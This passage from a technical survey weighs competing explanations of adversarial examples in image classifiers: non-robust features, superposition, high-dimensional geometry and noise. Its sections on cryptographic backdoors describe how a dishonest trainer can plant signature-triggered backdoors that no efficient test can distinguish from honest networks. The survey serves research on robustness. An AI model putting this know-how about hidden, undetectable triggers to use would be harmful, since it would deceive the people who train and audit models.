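This result does not contradict the hidden-direction task, whose inputs are not Gaussian but look Gaussian to a learner without the secret. The method is also far from practical for images, because even for small $r$ its running time is about $d^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, where $\varepsilon$ is the extra error allowed. With $K=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the exponent is around 100.

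## The view that adversarial examples come from predictive but fragile features

The tasks that Bubeck and colleagues constructed contain an extra coordinate that reveals the class, but a small change can erase it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that ordinary photographs contain many such cues. A network trained only for accuracy learns to use them because they help, and an attacker can fool it by reversing them. On this view, the fragility comes largely from the data and seems strange to people only because they don't notice the cues.

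### Useful features and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. They scale each feature so that it has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is *$\rho$-useful*, for some $\rho>0$, if

$$\mathbb E\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\geq\rho .$$

It is *$\gamma$-robustly useful* if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for every input:

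$$\mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\geq0$, so the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

In this model, a classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its features. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for being useful, but under adversarial training, a feature the attacker can reverse does more harm than good.

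Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each class is a Gaussian cloud, with opposite means and the same spread. An example with two coordinates illustrates this, using numbers that are not theirs. The "broad" coordinate averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The "narrow" coordinate averages $\pm0.1$ with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it predicts the class better. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40, and it is right 98.7% of the time.

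An attacker who may move the input by a distance of 0.2 uses nearly all of it on the narrow coordinate. This changes that coordinate's correlation with the label from 0.89 to $-0.89$ and lowers the classifier's accuracy to 9%. Using the full distance on the broad coordinate would only lower its correlation from 0.71 to 0.57. A classifier that ignores the narrow coordinate is right 84% of the time on clean inputs and 79% of the time under attack.

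For a slightly relaxed version of this problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that robust training learns the true means but overestimates the spread. It replaces each variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\sigma^2+\tfrac14\sigma^4},$$

where $\lambda$ shrinks as the attacker's limit grows. At $\lambda=10$, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.85 instead of 1 and 40, and the classifier is right 86% of the time, or 79% under attack. Here robustness costs accuracy because the narrow coordinate is a good cue. That isn't always the case. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem that has a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier, which ordinary training misses and robust training finds.

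### Taking the fragile features out of the data

If the fragility comes from the data, changing the data should reduce it. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network. They treated the activations in the network's last layer before the output as its representation of an image. For each training image, they picked another image at random, adjusted its pixels until its representation matched the training image's, and gave it the training image's label. Anything in the adjusted image that the adversarially trained network doesn't use should come from the randomly picked image, so it shouldn't predict the label.

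They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's representation. The table shows the percentage of the original test set that each network classified correctly, with attacks limited in $L_2$ norm.

| Training images | Training method | Clean | Attack, 0.25 | Attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
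| Original | Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Ordinary | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Rebuilt from the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training can therefore produce a network with some robustness, but the effect is smaller under stronger attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the construction and tested it with AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for RobustBench scores. They report a robust accuracy of about 12% at an $L_\infty$ limit of 4/255, half the usual limit. When they trained on rebuilt images with objectives other than classification, the lowest robust accuracy was 0.23%. They conclude that the data are not the only source of the vulnerability.

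### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues' best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain something useful. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class and used projected gradient descent to perturb the image, within an $L_2$ distance of 0.5, so as to push an ordinary network towards classifying it as the target. They labelled each perturbed image with its target class, so to a person the new training set looks like mislabelled photographs. They then trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on clean, correctly labelled images.

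With random target classes, the fresh network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. When Ilyas and colleagues instead gave every image the label of the next class in the list, the network classified 43.7% correctly. On larger photographs in nine classes, the two figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on a separate test set that other researchers collected later, so the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the original test set.

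The shifted version is more surprising because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong class. A network that learned from the visible shapes would give clean images the shifted label, but the fresh network did so for only 16.2% of them.

A calculation with the two Gaussian coordinates shows how a learner can get the right answers from wrong labels (it is not from the paper). Flip every label, and let the attacker move each input by 0.2 towards its new class. The narrow coordinate used to average 0.1 on the side of the true class. It now averages $-0.1+0.2=0.1$ on the side of the new label, so its relation to the labels is the same as in clean data. The broad coordinate has moved by only 0.005, so it averages $-0.995$ and points the wrong way. In general, a coordinate with class means $\pm\mu$ that the attack moves by $\delta$ has an average of

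$$-\mu+\delta$$

on the side of the new label. The learner gets its sign right exactly when $\delta>\mu$, that is, when the attack is large enough to reverse the feature. The best linear classifier for the relabelled data is right on 91% of clean inputs, although every label it learned from was wrong.

### Does the fresh network just copy the old one?

In the same example, random labels make the $\mu$ term average to zero, so only the perturbation remains. It moves the broad coordinate by 0.005 and the narrow one by 0.2, the same 1 to 40 ratio as the attacked classifier's weights. With enough data, a learner that averages the label times the input therefore recovers the attacked classifier up to scale.

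This makes the random-label version weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the large weight were on a coordinate unrelated to the class, so that the fragility was just a defect. The learner would copy the defect, but it would also copy the small weight on the broad coordinate, and it would do as well on clean data as the original. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found this kind of leak in real images. Robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the random-label version's 88% accuracy.

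The shifted version avoids this problem. If the attacked classifier's large weight were a defect, the learner would get the broad coordinate backwards and gain nothing from the other coordinate, so it would score below chance. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to Goh along these lines in *Discussion and Author Responses*. Robust features in the shifted data agree with the original class, and a small perturbation can't make them agree with the new one.

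Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the experiment is a case of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one. Engstrom and colleagues accept this if it means that the new network comes to use the same features. The perturbations can't be encoding the old network's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. And if the old network's fragile features didn't help classify clean data, a network that imitated them wouldn't classify it well either.

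### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that one can also construct adversarial examples that teach a fresh network nothing useful. He trained ten further networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. He then searched for a perturbation that makes the attacked network $f$ answer with the target class while the ten others, $f_1,\dots,f_{10}$, keep the correct answer. The search minimises

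$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\tfrac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y).$$

The search is meant to avoid patterns that really belong to the target class, since those would also push the other networks toward that class, and to use weaknesses specific to $f$ instead. At an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255, these perturbations made $f$ predict the target class in 98.6% of cases. They made a newly trained network do so in only 0.8% of cases, compared with 52.1% for ordinary gradient attacks.

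Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with the shifted classes:

| Perturbations used | Correct label on clean images | Shifted label on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient attack, $L_\infty$ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $L_\infty$ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary gradient attack, $L_2$ | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, $L_2$ | 2.8% | 70.8% |

When he used his own attack, the fresh network learned to associate the visible shapes with their wrong labels and scored far below chance. So a network can have both kinds of adversarial examples within the same distance of the same images. He concludes that standard attacks find features, "but bugs are abundant as well".

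His results for the ordinary attack also show how much the experiment's outcome depends on its settings. Under the $L_\infty$ limit, the fresh network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found. Its accuracy of 23.7% was still well above chance, so the perturbations did contain useful features, but the visible shapes had more influence.

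Nakkiran adds a toy problem in which the data contain no fragile cue. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. If black is $-1$ and white is $+1$, a linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 such images until it had fitted even the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, so the fragility came from memorising the wrong labels.

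Engstrom and colleagues reply that they meant to claim only that useful, non-robust features exist, not that these features cause all adversarial examples. They argue that because such features exist, removing every defect from a network would still leave it vulnerable. Nakkiran's results don't contradict this weaker claim, but they do mean that finding an adversarial example isn't enough to show where it comes from.

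### Features that help with labels and little else

Li and colleagues question whether non-robust features deserve to be called useful. They trained networks on images rebuilt from an ordinary network, as in the control experiment above, but without using the labels. They tried three training objectives:

- In contrastive learning, the network learns to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair.
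- In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches.
- A diffusion model learns to remove noise.

They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's representation and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the original images gave.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across these three objectives and ordinary classification was 0.79 for images with robust features and 0.31 for images with non-robust features. The gap was wider on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, where images with non-robust features had a ratio of 0.65 for ordinary classification, 0.14 for the diffusion model and 0.07 for contrastive learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one kind of training. They also report that adversarial examples transfer poorly between networks trained with different objectives.

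This result narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues without refuting it. Their definition only requires a feature to predict the label, and a pattern can do that without helping to fill in a missing patch. But if different training objectives make different fragile features useful in the same images, the data can't be the whole explanation. Engstrom and colleagues had already allowed for this, noting that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples. Networks trained with other objectives can also be vulnerable. Salvatore and colleagues note that this is true of CLIP, a large model trained contrastively on images and their captions.

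Li and colleagues compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, by which they mean a meaningless mark that an attacker adds to the training images of one class. The mark predicts the label in the training data, so the network learns to associate it with that class. This differs from a cryptographic backdoor, whose key doesn't predict the label because the training data never contain it.

### Many features in few directions

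Ilyas and colleagues don't say how a network represents its fragile features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that these features respond to small patterns entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. Two more recent papers look for the entanglement inside the network, building on the idea of *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, but the directions can't all be at right angles, so every feature interferes slightly with others.

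Suppose a layer represents feature $i$ by the unit vector $v_i$, and an input activates it with strength $a_i$. When the network reads off feature $j$, it gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,\langle v_i,v_j\rangle .$$

An ordinary image activates few features, so the sum is small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the signs so that they all push the reading of feature $j$ in the same direction. If $k$ features are spread evenly over $n$ dimensions, a change of length 1 in the strengths $a_i$ can move the reading by up to $\sqrt{k/n}$, compared with 1 if the features don't overlap (this estimate is not from either paper). With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is about 2.2. This effect is modest for one layer, so it would have to build up over many layers to explain the fragility of deep networks.

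Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that interference between features builds up, and they tested its link to adversarial vulnerability in a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units and is trained to reconstruct them. The network packs in more features when each input contains fewer of them. The researchers trained 30 such networks on inputs of different density and found that vulnerability mostly rose with the amount of packing, with one marked dip. The link also held in reverse, with adversarial training reducing the packing. Interference between features was about twice as strong in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

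For real image classifiers, they have only the second half of this evidence. Nobody can directly set or measure the amount of superposition in such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. About 126 features were active in the last stage of the network on an ordinary image, compared with 351 after a gradient attack.

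These measurements fit both the superposition explanation and the account of Ilyas and colleagues. If adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, the network has fewer features to represent, and an autoencoder should be able to reconstruct its activations more easily. The lower superposition could then result from dropping those features rather than cause the robustness.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They built a task in which the input lists evidence for each of $k$ classes and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network must pass this information through a layer with fewer than $k$ dimensions. Because an exact rule determines the correct answer, they could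 check that a perturbation had changed the network's answer without changing the correct one.

They also derived the most effective perturbation for switching the answer from class $j$ to class $l$:

$$\delta\propto W^\top(w_l-w_j),$$

where $W$ is the first layer's weight matrix and $w_j$ is the direction in which the network reads off class $j$. The perturbations that gradient attacks found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this formula (1 would be the same direction). The close match is not surprising, since the network is linear and the formula is just the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. The more informative result is that attacks on image classifiers with a narrow layer before the answer also had the structure that the theory predicts.

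Superposition also suggests a different interpretation of the relabelling experiment. In Gorton and Lewis's view, the perturbation is a mixture of useful features that interfere with the target class, so a fresh network can learn from it, at least if it packs its features in a similar way.

### The same experiment with a backdoor key

By the formal definition alone, a backdoor would count as a non-robust feature. For example, the output of the majority-vote classifier with an added signature check predicts the label perfectly, and the key holder can reverse it with a small change, so it is useful and non-robust. Nakkiran makes a more general objection to the definition. He argues that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data, so every distribution has non-robust features.

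Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, crediting Goh, that their definition includes combinations of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. The backdoored majority vote is such a combination. They answer that their experiments rule out such combinations as an explanation of their results, because a network trained on the relabelled images would then not do well on clean ones. The same reasoning gives a prediction, not taken from any of these papers, that distinguishes a backdoor key from a non-robust feature.

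We start with a two-class image classifier that has a signature backdoor, modified so that a valid signature reverses the classifier's answer. We use the key to add a valid signature to every training image, and we label each image with the opposite class. (The modification is needed because, in the original backdoor, one bit of the input encodes the class that the key holder wants, and that bit would reveal the new label.) We then train a fresh network, with no backdoor, on these images.

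The signature contains no information about the class that the fresh network could learn. The ordinary features, both robust and non-robust, are as informative as before, but they all indicate the opposite label. The perturbation doesn't change any useful coordinate, so $\delta=0$ in the formula $-\mu+\delta$ and every sign is wrong. In the Gaussian example, the new classifier would be right on 1.3% of clean inputs, compared with 91% after the gradient attack. If ordinary training on the images gives 95% accuracy, the fresh network should score about 5% on clean images, where guessing gives 50%.

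The prediction depends on the fresh network responding to signed images almost as it does to clean ones, which is plausible when the signature changes only the lowest bits. The cosine network's key changes images much more. Clean images would be unlike anything in the training data of a fresh cosine network trained only on shifted images, so it would score near chance on them. In neither case should the fresh network score above chance on clean images, whereas the network in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues did.

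Nakkiran ran an experiment close to this one without a cryptographic key, and so did Ilyas and colleagues. Nakkiran's perturbations exploit weaknesses specific to one network, as a key does, and the fresh network's scores of 2.5% and 2.8% are below the 10% that guessing gives. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their shifted version with perturbations aimed at an adversarially trained network. Those perturbations were too weak to change that network's answers and contained no strongly predictive non-robust features. The fresh network gave the correct label for 5.8% of clean images and the shifted label for 65.5%.

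Neither of these experiments involved a key, so a score below chance would not show that a perturbation has a cryptographic origin. But a key can't produce a score above chance, so the 43.7% that Ilyas and colleagues obtained is evidence that the perturbations found by ordinary gradient attacks are mostly unlike a backdoor key.

The experiment is not evidence that the attacked network had no backdoor. The whole procedure, from the gradient attack to the final test, is efficient, so by the transfer rule it must give practically the same result on an honest network as on one with a white-box undetectable backdoor.

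## The view that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples unavoidable

On both the hardness view and the feature view, a robust classifier may well exist, even if nobody has managed to learn it. But in 2018 several groups of researchers showed that for some kinds of high-dimensional data, any classifier that makes a few mistakes must have a mistake close to almost every input, however it was trained. Their argument rests on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that is not very small.

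### A 1% error rate on Gaussian data

Suppose each input is a list of $d$ independent standard Gaussian numbers, and a classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong. One way to keep the errors far from most inputs is to put them all where the first coordinate exceeds 2.33, which is true of 1% of inputs. A typical input's first coordinate is near 0, so its nearest error is about 2.33 away.

No other arrangement does better. This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Write $\Phi(t)$ for the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below $t$, and $E_\eta$ for the set of points within distance $\eta$ of the error set $E$. If $E$ has probability $\Phi(a)$, then

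$$\Pr[E_\eta]\geq\Phi(a+\eta),$$

with equality when $E$ is everything on one side of a flat boundary. For an error rate of 1%, $a=-2.33$. At $\eta=2.33$ the right-hand side is $\Phi(0)=\tfrac12$, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. At $\eta=4.65$ it is 99%.

These distances don't depend on $d$, but the length of a typical input is about $\sqrt d$. For $d=784$, the size of an MNIST digit, 2.33 is 8% of the input's length. For a 224-by-224 colour image, with $d=150{,}528$, it is 0.6%. The distance grows only slowly as the error rate falls. Doubling it would require reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

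Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, worked out the version for strings of $n$ random bits, with distance measured by the number of flipped bits. Here errors are hardest to reach when they form a ball, the set of all strings within some number of flips of a centre. The number of places where a random string differs from the centre has a standard deviation of $\sqrt n/2$, so 2.33 standard deviations are about $1.17\sqrt n$ flips. That many flips raise the error rate from 1% to 50%, and twice as many raise it to 99%. For $n=784$, 33 flips are enough to reach 50%.

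The two scales are easy to mix up. A change of $\sqrt n$ bits is a small part of an $n$-bit string, but a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt d$ is the entire length of a Gaussian input. The difference matters for the $\sqrt d$ that Goldwasser and colleagues attach to natural adversarial examples. Even specialists can get the scale wrong. Diochnos and colleagues quote a bound for a sphere of radius 1 as $O(\sqrt n)$, although the original paper has $O(1/\sqrt n)$ and no two points on that sphere are more than 2 apart.

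### Spheres, cubes and generated images

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) gives the bound for the sphere. The classifier has to decide whether a random point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or a concentric sphere of radius 1.3. If it errs on a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about $-\Phi^{-1}(\mu)/\sqrt n$. This is the Gaussian result, scaled down to radius 1.

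A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Yet projected gradient descent along the inner sphere reached an error after an average distance of only 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests of 60 networks of three different designs, the average distance to an error was close to the theoretical maximum whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, so these networks were about as robust as their error rates allowed.

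The bound doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. One of the three designs compares a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates with a threshold, and it classifies every point correctly if all the weights lie between 0.59 and 1. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on fresh data at every step, it learned such weights. With only a million training points, most of the weights fell outside that range, although the network still made no mistakes on 20 million random inputs. A typical input spreads its length over all the coordinates, so the errors in the weights average out. An attacker can cause a mistake by concentrating the length on a coordinate whose weight is outside the range.

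*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust solution. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and points on the outer sphere are further from every other point. Linking every pair of points closer than a cutoff slightly above 1.41 joins the inner points into one tightly linked group and leaves the outer points isolated. Moving a new point a little doesn't change its links.

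Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved from spheres to the cube of all images whose $n$ values lie between 0 and 1. Let $U$ be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a class spread evenly over the whole cube would have density 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, a random image from it is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$, with probability at least

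$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If a class is spread evenly over a tenth of the cube, then $U=10$, and $\varepsilon=1$ gives 99.7%. Opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions.

The same formula holds for $L_\infty$ attacks, the kind researchers test most often, but at the usual limit of 8/255 it gives a probability below zero and so guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues have a tighter version for classes that take up very little of the cube. Without that restriction, the bound can't be improved much, because they know of sets that nearly match it.

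Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make assumptions about how images are generated rather than about their pixels. They assume that a generator, such as a neural network, turns a list of $d$ Gaussian numbers into an image, and that it is smooth, meaning that changing the list by a distance $t$ changes the image by at most $Lt$. If no class makes up more than half of the data, a change of length $2L$ is enough to alter any classifier's answer on at least 80% of images. When images are scaled to a typical length of $\sqrt d$, that change is small if $d$ is large and $L$ is not.

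Another theorem, about transfer, shows that if two classifiers rarely disagree, then for most images there is a single small perturbation that changes both of their answers. This doesn't fully explain the transfer observed in practice, because attackers find the perturbation without considering the second network.

Shafahi and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues both count any change in the classifier's answer as an adversarial example, even if the right answer has changed too. If a flat boundary divides Gaussian inputs into two equal classes, half of all inputs lie within 0.67 standard deviations of it, and even a perfect classifier would correctly change its answer when one of them crossed it. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the classifier's answer on the altered input with the right answer for that input. Fawzi and colleagues accept that, under their definition, small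 changes would fool people too if a smooth, high-dimensional generator produced natural images. They suggest that natural images don't come from such a generator, since small changes apparently don't fool people.

### An efficient way to reach the errors

The isoperimetric inequality shows only that nearby errors exist. An attacker with limited computing power might not be able to find them, in which case those errors would resemble the hidden pairs in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) ruled this out for data with independent coordinates, such as random bits or Gaussian numbers. If a classifier errs on a constant fraction of such inputs, a polynomial-time attack can turn almost any input into an error by changing $\sqrt n$ of its $n$ coordinates, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

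The attack is adapted from work on coin-tossing protocols, in which a cheating participant tries to bias a random bit that several parties generate together. In outline, the attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one she fills in the remaining coordinates at random many times and estimates how often the result is an error. She changes the coordinate only if doing so raises this estimate noticeably.

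The attack uses neither a key nor the network's weights, so for these data a keyless attack can reach all the nearby errors. But the attacker must be able to look up the right answers, and distance in the theorem is the number of changed coordinates, not Euclidean length. The theorem also doesn't cover photographs, because their neighbouring pixels are strongly related. It can't be extended to all data, because in the tasks that Garg and colleagues built, where every input carries a digital signature, the coordinates are far from independent and the attack is infeasible.

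### How much robustness real images would allow

If geometry fully explained natural adversarial examples, trained networks would be about as robust as their error rates permit, as they were on the spheres. The few measurements on real images suggest that networks are far less robust than that.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a set that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies as far as possible from the rest. They chose everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which the digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was 1.3. So no theorem that uses only the error rate can explain why that network's errors are so close.

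They also tried a boundary at right angles to a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The set beyond it contained only one digit in 10,000, but the average distance from a digit to that set was 0.084. A classifier whose errors lay in such a set would score very well in testing but be extremely fragile, and high-dimensional geometry would not have forced the errors to be there.

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limit with trained networks on images from a generator that imitates CIFAR-10. The table shows how large a change is enough to change the classification of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the typical image's length. In the third column, the altered image must be one that the generator can produce.

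| Classifier | Error rate | Change to another generated image | Any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical limit | – | 10 | 10 |
| VGG, ordinary training | 5.5% | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 3.9% | 0.59 | 0.020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.83 | 0.20 |

The ordinary networks change their answers at about a five-hundredth of the distance that the theorem allows. Fawzi and colleagues caution that their limit may be too high, because they estimated the generator's smoothness conservatively. When distance is measured in the generator's 100 input numbers, the limit doesn't depend on smoothness, and the networks come within a factor of 4 to 6 of it, or about 2.5 on photographs of house numbers. Geometry may therefore explain much of how easily the networks confuse one generated image with another, but it explains much less about the arbitrary pixel changes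 that attackers use.

The last two rows are more direct evidence that the error rate does not determine how large a change an attacker needs. If it did, robust models would have to be more accurate. The adversarially trained network makes four times as many errors as the ordinary one, but an attacker needs a change ten times as large. The same pattern appears in RobustBench, where the most robust CIFAR-10 model makes slightly more mistakes on clean images than the ordinary one.

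The geometric argument also depends on how many dimensions the data actually occupy. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. For Gaussian data in 20 dimensions, a distance of 2.33 is not small, because it is 52% of a typical input's length.

Low-dimensional data have a very large $U$ in the theorem for the cube. If every value in a class's images stays within a known half of the brightness range, then $U=2^{3072}$, and the formula guarantees nothing until $\varepsilon$ reaches about 18, two thirds of the length of a mid-grey image. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* explains that the probability tends to 1 in high dimension only if $U$ stays bounded. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can spread the class out by adding a little random noise to each image, then look for adversarial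 examples of the noisy images. The noise makes $U$ finite but can leave it enormous.

Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that dimension is not the main cause. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels, and ordinarily trained networks became much more fragile on the larger images. But Shafahi and colleagues proved that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the images' side length, so the extra fragility comes from training. They also compared 56-by-56 digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have almost the same number of dimensions, and found the photograph classifier far more vulnerable. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the photographs. They call the question in their title ill-posed because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

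A weaker geometric idea, which doesn't rely on the theorems, could explain some adversarial examples, but not all. Natural images fill only a thin sheet of image space, the network learns nothing in training about the rest, and attackers move images off the sheet. The table gives this some support, since in ordinary networks the smallest adversarial change of any kind is 20 to 30 times smaller than the smallest one that stays among generated images. But Salvatore and colleagues cite Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), who found adversarial examples on the sheet as well, and Gilmer and colleagues found theirs without leaving the sphere.

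### Noise as a reply

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the Gaussian inequality to the noise around a single image, which avoids assuming that the images themselves are Gaussian. Adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel spreads the noisy copies out in all directions, however few dimensions the original photographs occupy.

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per value, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image. The noise has a length of about 5.5, but by the inequality, at least half of the noisy copies lie within $0.1\times2.33\approx0.23$ of an error, which is less than half the usual $L_2$ limit. A network that occasionally misclassifies visibly noisy images must therefore also have adversarial examples near most of them.

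This argument is better than the original because its assumption is true by construction. It also allows for adversarial training to help, since a network can make fewer mistakes on noisy images while making more on clean ones. It doesn't explain why the network misclassifies noisy images that people still recognise.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li and colleagues also argue that geometry is a more direct cause than statistical factors. In one experiment, they removed the CIFAR-10 training images that ten shallow networks had always misclassified, reasoning that a network has to bend its boundaries to fit them. A network trained on the remaining images was more accurate under attack. The evidence is weak, however, because they used a one-step attack and acknowledge that a stronger one might eliminate the differences they found.

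### How many dimensions a network's "cat" has

Salvatore and colleagues agree that high dimension causes adversarial examples, but think earlier researchers looked at the wrong dimension. The number of pixels is fixed, and natural images have few dimensions. But networks differ in what Salvatore and colleagues call the *perceptual manifold* for a class, the set of all inputs that a network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence.

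To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then compute the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions and combine them into the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single direction and $D$ if they vary equally in all $D$ directions.

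For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. On ImageNet it was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even when the caption was a string of random letters. Samples from these sets look like noise to people.

A simple model shows why the dimension might matter. If the set is a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions inside a $D$-dimensional cube, the expected squared distance from a random image is roughly

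$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the ellipsoid's average radius. Each dimension that the set lacks adds a sixth. For $D=3{,}072$, the first term is 509 when $d=20$ and only 2 when $d=3{,}060$.

The model predicts that the class sets of more robust networks have fewer dimensions and lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues found both patterns in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the most robust ones, the dimension, measured by the participation ratio, fell to about 250, and the squared distance rose from near zero to about 600. For a few of the classes with the lowest dimension, such as horse and deer, some of the samples were recognisable pictures. This model accommodates adversarial training better than the other geometric accounts do, because training can change the dimension of the class sets.

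But the measured dimension depends on the distance. Every sample starts as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If an ordinary network needs only a tiny change to confidently classify the noise as a cat, the final sample is still almost the same noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about $3072/(1+3072/10^6)\approx3{,}063$ (this estimate is not from the paper), which is practically the measured value. The high dimension may therefore only reflect how easy the network is to fool. The correlations are real, but they don't establish that dimension causes fragility. The causal argument rests on the ellipsoid model.

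### Errors by geometry and errors by design

The geometric theorems require no dishonest trainer, no secret and no unproven assumption about computational hardness. They do require the classifier to make some errors already or, in the versions that count any change of answer as an adversarial example, to divide the data between classes. A backdoor does not require existing errors. For example, the majority vote on bit strings makes none, but it still has a vulnerable counterpart.

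Concentration of measure helps explain the backdoor, because in high dimensions an extremely rare set of inputs can easily be close to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues' checksum network, with 50 parity checks on 3,072 signs, reacts to only one random input in $2^{50}$. Packing inputs that rare into a single ball would make them hardest to reach, but a typical input would still be only about 220 sign changes from one. The checksum spreads them out so well that every input is within 51 sign changes of one.

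The rarity also defeats the polynomial-time attack. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker decides what to change by estimating how often random completions end in an error. On a classifier whose only errors are signature triggers, none of her completions will contain a valid signature, so every estimate is zero and gives her no guidance. If the classifier also makes ordinary mistakes on 1% of random bit strings, her estimates lead her to those mistakes, and she doesn't need the triggers.

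## The view that networks are too nearly linear

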